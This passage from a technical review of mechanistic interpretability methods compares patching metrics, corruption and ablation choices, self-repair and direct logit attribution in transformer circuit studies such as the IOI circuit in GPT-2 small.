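| Later year | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1; negative: 10.7 | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 |
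| Python documentation | seven head positions | three | two |

In all four experiments, using probability detected only some of the heads found with logit difference, and no others. The floor explains only why negative heads were missed. The other heads may have been missed because of the detection rule. A few heads with very large probability gains raise the standard deviation, which raises the cut-off for detection. If so, full rankings of the heads would agree better across metrics than these lists do.

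Zhang and Nanda also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts such as the one about the Eiffel Tower. Here they patched MLP blocks, five layers at a time, so the results do not concern heads directly. An influential earlier account held that the model retrieves a fact mainly at the last token of the subject's name. To check this, they added up the effects at that token over all layers and divided them by the effects at the middle tokens of the name:

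| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another subject's name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise added to the name | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token clearly dominates when the metric is probability. With logit difference, the last token is only slightly ahead when the subject is replaced with another name, and it is behind when the subject is corrupted with noise.

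The softmax could produce such a gap by itself. Suppose a two-way choice starts at a logit difference of −4, and patching one position adds 3 logits while patching another adds 6. The second effect is twice the first in logits, but the gains in probability are 25 and 86 percentage points, a ratio of 3.4. The effect therefore looks more concentrated at one position when measured in probability than when measured in logits.

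### What the logit difference cancels

Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference for most purposes. Their main example is a head that raises the logits of all names. It helps the model predict a name but doesn't affect the choice between Mary and John, so they argue that it doesn't belong in the IOI circuit. Suppose the two names have a probability of 10% each, and the head adds 1.5 to both logits. The probability of "Mary" rises to 26%, but the logit difference doesn't change.

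Whether the cancellation is an advantage depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A researcher studying how GPT-2 distinguishes between the two people should ignore this head, but the metric leaves out part of the explanation for why the model outputs "Mary" at all.

The cancellation can also fail when there are many right answers. In the date task, Zhang and Nanda add up the logits of all later years and subtract the logits of all earlier ones. After "1745", there are 54 later two-digit endings and 45 earlier ones. A patch that raised every year's logit by 1 would therefore raise the metric by 9, even though it doesn't favor later years over earlier ones. Using each group's average logit instead of its sum would fix this.

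A more serious weakness of the logit difference is that it cannot distinguish promoting the right answer from suppressing the wrong answer chosen for comparison. A head that raises the logit for "Mary" by 2 gets the same score as one that lowers the logit for "John" by 2. A high score therefore supports the claim that the choice between the two names depends on the head, but it doesn't show that the head promotes "Mary".

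Heimersheim and Nanda warn that logit difference can produce false positives. A corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that damages the model will tend to weaken that preference. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a patch leaves the model with no preference. The logit difference is then zero, and the normalised score is (0 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.5. This score would normally be read as the patch restoring half of the behaviour, but here the patch only destroyed the model's ability to choose between the answers. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the logits or log-probabilities of the two answers separately. Probability is less vulnerable to this error because a broken model rarely makes the right answer much more likely.

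The score also depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses. In the Eiffel Tower example, a head that only lowers the logit of "Rome" gets a high score if the comparison is Paris against Rome, but zero if it is Paris against London. The John and Mary sentences and pairs of matched prompts each have one obvious wrong answer, but an open-ended question may have dozens.

### Comparing the whole output

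KL divergence doesn't require researchers to choose a wrong answer for comparison, so they can use it on any text. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) recommends it partly for this reason. Its algorithm, ACDC, tests a model's connections one at a time and removes each one if doing so raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold. When the researchers had an early version of the algorithm maximise logit difference instead, the value swung between 1.5 and 5.0 in a single run, at times overshooting the full model's value of about 3.55. Minimising KL divergence avoids this problem because it reaches zero only when the two output distributions match exactly.

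In the final version, KL also recovered the published circuits better. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ACDC's choice of components matched the IOI circuit with a score of 0.88 using KL and 0.78 using the task's own metric, a form of logit difference. But a gradient-based importance score did worse with KL on the same test (0.67 against 0.73), so the advantage may be specific to using KL with ACDC. The paper also acknowledges that the published circuits are an imperfect standard, because the people who found them may have missed components or included unnecessary ones.

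The same experiments seem to contradict Zhang and Nanda on negative heads. ACDC never found the negative name movers when it optimised logit difference, and with KL it found them only at very small thresholds. Zhang and Nanda detected both heads easily using logit difference. The results differ because ACDC searched for components that *increase* the logit difference, so its objective favoured discarding negative heads, while Zhang and Nanda scored each head separately and kept the minus sign. Logit difference can therefore reveal negative heads if the researcher doesn't treat a higher value as better.

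In principle, KL has the opposite asymmetry to probability. The divergence after a patch cannot fall below zero, which limits how high a helpful head can score, but it has no upper limit, so a harmful head's score can be arbitrarily low. Yet in Zhang and Nanda's experiment with the first two names changed, patching with KL did not identify either negative head, so a score with no lower limit evidently doesn't guarantee detection.

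KL divergence also causes numerical problems because it has no upper limit. If the patched model gives some token a probability of exactly zero and the clean model does not, the divergence is infinite. A softmax in theory never outputs exactly zero, but computers round very small numbers to zero, and Wu and colleagues got infinite values in Pythia-160M. Their other KL experiments led to the same conclusions as their main metrics.

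*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which avoids infinities by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2

Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69. It saturates near the upper limit, so two patches that both move the output very far from the clean run will get nearly the same score.

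KL divergence covers the whole output distribution, so it also responds to changes unrelated to the task. If the clean and corrupted prompts lead to different predictions about punctuation, heads that affect punctuation will also receive nonzero scores. This is less of a problem when the prompts differ in only one respect. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports that KL highlighted the same heads in Llama-3.1-8B as a very different metric, which measures how similar an internal vector is to a reference vector. The comparison covers one instruction-following task and relies on heatmaps, with no correlation reported, so it shows that the strongest heads can stand out on both metrics but not that the full rankings agree.

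### Exploring and confirming

Accuracy measures only whether the right answer ranks first. Suppose a corrupted run has a logit difference of −2.5 and restoring each of three heads would add 1. Restoring any one head leaves the answer wrong, so all three score zero. Restoring all three makes the answer right, but if a researcher restores them one after another, the last one gets all the credit. Such measures can differ widely. When Xu ablated OLMo's first-token heads, accuracy fell sharply while the loss hardly changed.

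Heimersheim and Nanda ran a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. The rank of "Paris" jumps when they patch around layer 15, and its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference increases only modestly. A researcher could therefore single out a different layer depending on the metric they use.

They therefore match the metric to the purpose. In exploratory work, researchers patch components one at a time to find which are worth studying, and they need a continuous metric, roughly linear in the logits, that captures partial effects. In confirmatory work, they patch many components together to test a proposed circuit. Accuracy can be suitable there, since the question may simply be whether the model still answers correctly. If the circuit is correct, all the metrics should agree.

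They recommend computing several metrics, which takes almost no extra compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most where the metrics disagree. Agreement is stronger evidence than any single metric, as they say, but only because it guards against quirks of individual metrics. All the metrics come from the same patched run on the same prompts, so by Campbell and Fiske's standard their agreement is closer to reliability than to convergent validity. A badly chosen corrupted prompt would distort all of them.

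The strength of the intervention may also affect how much the choice of metric matters. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) tested this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. It compared the network with a simplified version while replacing some internal values with values from another image. It measured their agreement with three metrics: whether they chose the same digit, a clipped KL divergence and a clipped distance between their outputs.

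When each value had at most a 0.2 probability of being replaced, agreement was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every metric, and the confidence intervals overlapped. At a probability of 0.5, agreement was 0.67 measured by choice of digit and 0.58 measured by KL divergence, and those intervals did not overlap.

These results are weak evidence about attention heads. The overlap under mild intervention is partly a ceiling effect, since the intervals were 0.067 wide and the results all fell within 0.05 of each other. The metrics are also in different units, so a gap between 0.67 and 0.58 doesn't show that they would rank two explanations differently.

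However, there is a mathematical reason to expect something similar for heads. If a patch changes the logit of the right answer by a small amount δ, that answer's probability p changes by about p(1 − p)δ. On a single prompt, small effects on that logit therefore have about the same proportions in logits and in probability, but large effects don't. Across prompts, even small effects can rank differently on the two measures, because p(1 − p) is largest where p is near 0.5.

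Asiaee's main contribution is a method for computing confidence intervals on such scores that stay valid even if researchers keep checking their results and stop when they like them. Applied to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small, it gave average recoveries of 0.96 to 0.97, with a margin of about 0.005 after 2,000 samples. Three heads recovered almost as much as 13. These are precise estimates of the clipped, normalised logit difference, but Asiaee states that the method cannot show whether the chosen metric captures the mechanism.

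### Whether the function-vector score has a floor

The function-vector score is a difference in probabilities, so it has the same floor as Zhang and Nanda's probability metric. If the right answer has a probability of 0.04 on the shuffled prompt, no head can score below −0.04 on that prompt. Researchers mostly use the score to pick the highest-ranked heads, and the floor has little effect on that choice, but it matters if they treat a score near zero as evidence that a head has no effect. Wang used a log-probability measure and found six heads in Pythia-410M that opposed the right label. The function-vector score could have made such heads look inactive on prompts where the right answer was already improbable.

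The baseline can also distort the top of the ranking. Suppose one head adds 2 logits on tasks where the shuffled prompt leaves the right answer at 0.1%, and another adds 0.5 on tasks where that prompt leaves it at 50%. In a two-way choice, their scores are 0.006 and 0.12, so the second head scores about 20 times higher with a quarter of the effect in logits. Researchers who average over many tasks will tend to find the heads that matter on tasks the model can nearly do already. Low baselines might also help explain why Yin and Steinhardt found such low scores in Llama 2, though nobody seems to have tested this.

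Some versions of the score can avoid the floor. Pinier and colleagues selected their function-vector heads with attribution patching, which extends the slope of the probability curve in a straight line. If a head lowers an answer's logit by 2 from a starting probability of 0.03, exact patching gives a change of about −0.026. The straight-line estimate is −0.058, which would make the probability negative. An estimated score may therefore reveal harmful heads better than the exact score, though its size is no longer a possible change in probability. Recomputing the exact score with log-probabilities would remove the floor without this side effect. It would need only the patched runs that researchers already have, and would also show how far the ranking depends on the baseline.

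## How the corrupted prompt and the ablation change the scores

A patching score reflects only what differs between two prompts, so it can miss heads that the model needs. A head that detects landmarks in general gives the same output for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so it scores zero even if the model relies on it heavily. Which heads look important therefore depends partly on the corrupted prompt researchers choose or, in an ablation, on the value they substitute for a head's output.

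### Noise or another name

Researchers mostly corrupt prompts in one of two ways. Symmetric token replacement swaps the key word for a similar one with the same number of tokens, such as one landmark for another. Gaussian noising adds random numbers to the key word's input vectors, using noise whose standard deviation is usually three times that of the token vectors. Noising doesn't require a matched pair of prompts, but the noisy vectors don't correspond to any text.

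Zhang and Nanda applied both methods to the second "John" in the IOI sentences, using the detection rule from their comparison of metrics:

| Metric | Heads found with both | With replacement only | With noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7, 11.10 | none | 3.0 |
| KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7, 11.10 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10 |
| Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 10.7 | 8.10, 9.9 | 0.10, 3.0, 11.10 |

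The lists differ on every metric, but by only one head on logit difference. That head, 3.0, is a duplicate-token head in the published circuit, so noise did slightly better on that metric.

The scores for head 0.10 are more worrying. Wang and colleagues found that this head helps the model, much as the duplicate-token heads do, but under noise all three metrics gave it a negative score, though only KL divergence and probability put it beyond the cut-off. Zhang and Nanda point out that the head is in the first layer, where it reads the noisy vector directly, and that its usual attention largely disappears. This can't be the whole explanation, because patching restores the head's clean output. Either later components respond wrongly to that output amid the noise, or the head's noisy output happened to favour the right answer.

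On the task of completing a date range with a later year, the methods disagreed more, even with logit difference. Replacement found five heads, four of which earlier studies had also found. Noise found three of those five and five others, three of which had negative scores. On the Python task, noise again gave messy results, but both methods identified the two heads that an earlier study had found to copy the missing argument name.

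Noise also changed the results for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. When Zhang and Nanda restored MLP blocks at the last token of the subject's name, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that hardly showed under replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, however, replacement gave peaks up to four times sharper, and on multiplication the two methods nearly agreed. Because the difference varies by task, no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into the other.

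Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's mechanism instead of just removing information. On clean IOI sentences, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the circuit still works normally, and the name movers put a similar share of their attention on "John", now the right name. Under noise, they put 0.26 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". A working model that couldn't tell which name was repeated would also divide its attention about evenly, so this split alone doesn't show that the mechanism broke.

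A second experiment gives better evidence. Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, in each corrupted run. This recovered 1.04 times the lost logit difference in runs corrupted by replacement. In runs corrupted by noise, it recovered only 0.49 times the loss, and the name movers' attention did not return to normal. The noise can't have altered the two earlier names, because each position in the text receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so some other disturbed signal must have reached the name movers. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and it comes from one circuit in one small model.

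### Which word changes

With logit difference, which word Zhang and Nanda corrupted mattered more than whether they used noise or replacement. Changing the second "John" revealed three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Replacing the two earlier names with unrelated ones revealed all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads. The two lists share only three of nine heads. Adding noise to the two earlier names revealed the same five heads as replacing them.

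The circuit explains this result. When both earlier names change, the corrupted prompt no longer contains "Mary". Restoring an S-inhibition head can redirect the name movers, but they have no "Mary" to copy, so only a head whose clean output already carries "Mary" can restore the answer. When only the second "John" changes, both names are still in the prompt. Restoring an S-inhibition head can then help recover the answer by redirecting several name movers at once, while restoring one name mover recovers only that head's contribution.

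Wang and colleagues' circuit predicts which heads each change should reveal, and the results agree with it, so this variation shouldn't be called unreliability. One corrupted prompt reveals heads that select the name, and the other reveals heads that carry it. The negative score for head 0.10 is an exception, because nothing in the circuit predicts that signalling a repeated name should hurt the answer. It looks like what Campbell and Fiske would call a method effect. Even noise and replacement don't test quite the same thing. Noise leaves the model less certain between the names, while replacement makes it favour the opposite answer. The average probability of "Mary" is 0.13 under noise and 0.03 under replacement.

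Heimersheim and Nanda list other ways to corrupt an IOI sentence. Adapted to the clean prompt "Mary and John … John", where the right answer is "Mary", some of their examples become:

| Corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|
| "Mary and John … Mary" | the right name and its position |
| "John and Mary … Mary" | the right name but not its position |
| "Mary and John … Alice" | whether any name is repeated |
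| "Alice and Bob … Charlie" | everything that depends on the names |

In "John and Mary … Mary", the repeated name is still the second of the two names. The S-inhibition heads rely mainly on that position, so they should score close to zero with this corrupted prompt, even though the circuit depends on them. A low score from a single corrupted prompt is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant.

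Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes to the prompt to explore what individual heads do, and changing every relevant feature to test a whole circuit. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, follows similar reasoning, using one corrupted prompt that changes the correct option's symbol and another that changes its content.

### Restoring and breaking

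The direction of the patch matters too. Restoring clean activations in a corrupted run is known as denoising, and the reverse as noising, though neither has to involve random noise. They may sound like mirror images, but Heimersheim and Nanda show with a simple example that they can find different components. Suppose a component C depends on two others, A and B:

| Intervention | C needs both A and B | C needs either A or B |
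|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | no effect, because B is still corrupted | restores the output |
| Break A in the clean run | breaks the output | no effect, because B still works |

Heads can form an AND arrangement when a later head depends on an earlier one, or an OR arrangement when a backup head can take over. A score of zero from either intervention may therefore mean only that the researcher used the wrong intervention.

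*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third arrangement, the ADDER, in which each input makes its own contribution. Breaking components one at a time finds all the inputs to AND and ADDER arrangements but can miss inputs to an OR. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes both breaking and restoring components to tell the arrangements apart. An input to an AND should matter only when broken, an input to an OR only when restored, and an input to an ADDER in both cases.

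A late component can also get a high restoration score because of what earlier components did. In another invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects what the head did, but restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted. Breaking either the head or the neuron makes the model lose the answer.

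Restoring several layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one separately. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring MLP layers, Zhang and Nanda found that the joint effects peaked at 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sums of the single-layer effects. The peak for any single layer was fairly weak. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or the wider patch may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. Either way, the score measures the effect of restoring the whole window. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that the layer where tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit.

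### What replaces the head

Ablation involves no corrupted run, but the researcher still has to replace the head's output with something. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement can do damage. It can delete information the head was providing, or it can insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. Only the damage from deletion shows what the model loses without the head. With spoofing, later heads may act as though Alice were in the text, for example, because the replacement came from a sentence about her.

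To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use the constant value that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(output with the head fixed at a, normal output)

Here L measures how far the altered output is from the normal one, and the average is over all the task's prompts. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best fixed value, because a randomly chosen replacement is a mixture of fixed values, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one.

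They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using IOI sentences:

| Method | What replaces the output | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | the average over the task's prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | the output on another random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
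| Counterfactual | the output on the same sentence with random names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | the least damaging constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation. The two methods also rank components differently by importance, as zero ablation's lower rank correlation with counterfactual ablation shows. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation for comparison because they consider it the best of the earlier methods. Optimal ablation's closer agreement with it is therefore evidence for optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is itself a good measure.

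Li and Janson attribute all the extra damage to spoofing, but Miller and colleagues suggest another explanation for part of it. Zero ablation removes any contribution that is constant across the prompts, such as an equal boost to the logits of all names. Mean ablation keeps this contribution, and optimal ablation can keep it too. Miller and colleagues say that researchers should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if they take that mechanism as given. The effect of removing the constant contribution is therefore irrelevant only if the researcher wants to know how the model chooses between names.

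The average may not be neutral either. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, moved the outputs of the last third of a model's layers 20% of the way towards their average over a set of maths solutions, then checked how well the model predicted the token three places ahead. In three models, accuracy on tokens that were just a space rose from about 0.02 to between 0.79 and 0.95. This happened because the intervention made a space the models' top prediction at 70% to 91% of positions, whatever the right answer was.

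In Li and colleagues' experiment, the early layers seemed specialised for maths compared with encyclopedia text because maths solutions contain more spaces and intervening on the late layers seemed to do less harm on maths. Excluding the spaces reversed the effect in all three models. The experiment altered whole layers at every position, so it doesn't show that averaging one head's output has a comparable effect. But averaging a head's output could also seem less harmful on a task where most answers are "yes", if the average output pushes the model towards "yes".

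Li and Janson also corrupted the subject's name in factual-recall prompts with an optimised constant instead of Gaussian noise. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 of GPT-2 XL at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. They conclude that the constant locates the relevant layers more precisely. The high peak is partly a result of the tuning, because they chose the constant for each component to make recovery as complete as possible. The low scores elsewhere are better evidence, since the tuning should have raised those too.

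### One circuit, many scores

These choices can change the conclusion about a whole circuit. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in which units they studied, whether they altered whole components or single connections, which replacement values and token positions they used, which direction they patched in, and whether they altered the circuit or everything outside it.

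Wang and colleagues had reported that the IOI circuit preserved 87% of the model's logit difference after they replaced the outputs of everything outside it with averages. Miller and colleagues varied the procedure:

- Altering connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores.
- Using values from other prompts instead of averages generally gave lower scores.
- Altering every token position, not just those outside the circuit's specified positions, also lowered the score.

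Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The median was well above 100% when the researchers altered connections at specific positions, the method they consider closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. It varied widely between sentences even under a fixed procedure, so the original 87% describes the average sentence better than it describes most individual ones.

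Li and Janson found that the ablation method similarly affects how the hand-built circuit compares with circuits found by a search algorithm. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error than the hand-built one. With the other ablation methods, even smaller circuits had 84% to 85% less error. The hand-built circuit therefore looks nearly as good as possible with optimal ablation but poor with the other methods.

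A tiny transformer built to follow a known program shows that better measurement alone wouldn't settle such disagreements. The model reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so resample ablation leaves the connection out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so it includes the connection. Three search algorithms based on resampling had seemed to make mistakes on this model because earlier researchers judged them against the zero-ablation circuit. When Miller and colleagues judged them against the resampling circuit and had all three work with connections, the algorithms made no mistakes.

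### States the model never reaches

A more general objection applies to almost every intervention on a model's internals. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that interventions often put a model into states it never reaches on real inputs. Suppose the model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that enough such swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

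They also measured the effect in three methods that alter parts of a model's internal vectors, and all three produced unnatural states. They didn't test patching whole heads. A patched head's output is natural for that head because it comes from a real prompt, but it may never occur together with the other heads' outputs. Token replacement avoids unnatural inputs but doesn't prevent these unnatural combinations.

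Some departures are harmless. If the next layer ignores a particular direction in the vector, a change in that direction can't affect its output. The harmful cases include those where the change activates a pathway that real inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that assigns an input to class A if its three hidden units add up to more than zero. They patch class B inputs by adding the average difference between the classes:

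| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The model classifies both patched inputs as class A. For the first, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is never active on natural inputs. Someone who looked only at the totals would think the patch had reproduced the normal mechanism. For the second, the effect involves a unit that is active on natural inputs, so the same intervention can be misleading on one input and not on another.

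An intervention can also seem harmless on the prompts tested but change the answer in another context. Grant and colleagues show this by extending the same network. They advise researchers to repeat interventions in different contexts, though no practical set of tests could cover them all.

Whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. If a patch restores the answer through a normally dormant pathway, the score still accurately measures the patch's effect, but it would be wrong to conclude that the head normally produces the answer that way. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the absence of dormant pathways as a common assumption of activation patching, and argues that researchers should state these common assumptions.

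It is unclear how often dormant pathways distort real results. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a dispute in which one group showed that patching part of a vector can work through a dormant pathway and another questioned how common this is. Grant and colleagues' examples are built by hand, and they acknowledge that they have no general way to identify harmful departures from natural states. They reduced these departures in one method by penalising them during training, but note that this doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways are removed.

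*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, automatically checks for this distinction. It flags patched activations that are far from the natural ones, then labels them harmless if they have a small effect on the output and harmful if they have a large one. The distance is useful to report, but the labels are less reliable, because a large effect may come from the head's normal mechanism, and an activation with a small effect in one context may change the model's behavior in another.

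## From causal effect to the role of a head

Researchers often get from an intervention score to a description of a head in three steps:

1. Changing the head's output changes the model's answer.
2. So the head contributes to the answer when nobody interferes.
3. So the head performs a particular operation, such as copying a name.

The first step is a measurement. The second is a claim that the intact model depends on the head, and the third is a claim about what operation the head performs. The inference from each step to the next can fail, and so can the inference from a low score to the conclusion that a head is unimportant.

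### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two quantities that could each be called a component's importance. A component's direct effect is the change in the answer's logit when its output changes and every other component's output stays at its normal value. Its total effect also includes the change in the logit that comes from later components responding to the altered output. Ablation measures the total effect, while direct logit attribution approximates the direct effect.

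For the S-inhibition heads, the total effect is much larger than the direct one. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was usually smaller in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. This is more puzzling, because ablating a component removes its direct contribution and may also break later components that rely on it, so the total effect should be at least as large as the direct one. They tested the model on factual prompts, such as which sport a given athlete plays, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts.

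An invented example shows how this can happen. The numbers are contributions to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John":

| Component | Intact model | Head A removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Backup head | 0.2 | 1.4 | +1.2 |
| Negative head | −1.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Everything else | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| **Logit difference** | **3.2** | **3.1** | **−0.1** |

Direct logit attribution gives head A a score of 2, and ablation gives it 0.1. After ablation, the backup head restores 1.2 of the lost logits. Another 0.7 comes back because the negative head, as in copy suppression, has less to oppose. The negative head was already cancelling that 0.7 in the intact model, so head A's net contribution was 1.3. Neither score equals this, but a researcher could measure it by removing head A while holding the backup head at its normal output.

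McGrath and colleagues describe the two extremes with a toy model. In pure erasure, a later component always cancels whatever the first one adds. In pure self-repair, the later component does nothing until the first one is ablated, then supplies the missing amount. Ablating the first component has zero total effect in both cases, but in the intact model it makes no net contribution under erasure and provides the whole answer under self-repair. A near-zero ablation score therefore can't show by itself that the intact model makes no use of a head.

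### Backup heads and self-repair

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small were the first known case. Wang and colleagues identified them as the eight heads with the largest direct effects after removing the three name movers. Before the removal, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. "Backup" describes what these heads did after the intervention, and for half of them it is a poor guide to what they did before.

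Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout and still compensated, so dropout can't be the general explanation. In its middle layers, compensation restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from attention layers taking over, but by layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP blocks that lowered the answer's logit less than before.

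Those experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For a few heads with large direct effects, the direct effect hardly predicted the damage from ablation, so researchers can't correct ablation scores by multiplying them by a constant.

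Rushing and Nanda also report anecdotally that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to undergo self-repair. If that holds up, self-repair is unlikely to explain why Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads alone did so little harm to few-shot accuracy.

Some of the repair involves no other component. Just before unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that pushes in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes it longer. Removing that head shortens the stream, the model divides by a smaller number S′, and every remaining contribution grows:

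change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to cap the percentages at 0 and 100, which can make noise look like repair.

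This problem is smaller when researchers measure a logit difference. Rescaling multiplies the difference by the same 1.02, but that adds only 0.07 to a gap of 3.5 between the logits of two names.

Rushing and Nanda think that circuit searches can usually tolerate self-repair, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even with reduced scores. Borderline heads are more likely to be missed, as are heads in narrow tasks where the repair may be nearly complete. Wang and colleagues studied such a task. They tested each head in their circuit by removing it after removing other heads, usually the rest of its class. Every head's removal changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. But because they chose the other heads to expose an effect, the test shows only that each head *can* matter, not that it does in the intact model.

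The label "backup" has also become more doubtful. On general text, Rushing and Nanda found cases where the backup name movers moved names even though no component was disabled. The heads also began moving names when the researchers fed them the residual stream that the ordinary name movers read. They may be name movers that are usually inactive because other heads have already moved the name.

### When direct logit attribution misleads

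Direct logit attribution avoids self-repair because it doesn't intervene on the model. But it assumes that a head's output stays in the residual stream through the final layer. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found that this assumption is false for head 0.2 of GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer.

They tracked how much of the head's output b remained in the residual stream a with the ratio (a · b)/‖b‖², which is 1 if all of b is there and 0 if none is. The ratio stayed near 1 until layer 2, where the attention heads reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote roughly the opposite of head 0.2's output. When the researchers prevented those six from reading that output, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to it rather than opposing it by coincidence.

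Attribution counts head 0.2's full contribution and counts the opposing contributions of the six erasing heads separately. On ordinary text, head 0.2's contribution had a correlation of −0.70 with that of the erasing heads, which cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent effect on the choice between the model's top two predictions.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to expose the problem. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and attribution credits head 0.2 with favouring "bottom" over "top". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its score barely changed. They conclude that the head doesn't contribute directly to the prediction, but the test shows only that its push towards "bottom" doesn't depend on the sentence. They had chosen "bottom" because it matched this nearly constant output.

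They recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers, which should cancel a constant push. IOI studies already do this by varying the names, so the name movers' attribution scores are fairly safe from this error.

The example concerns one head in one small model, but erasure appears to be common in larger ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors have the same length, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers varied the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match.

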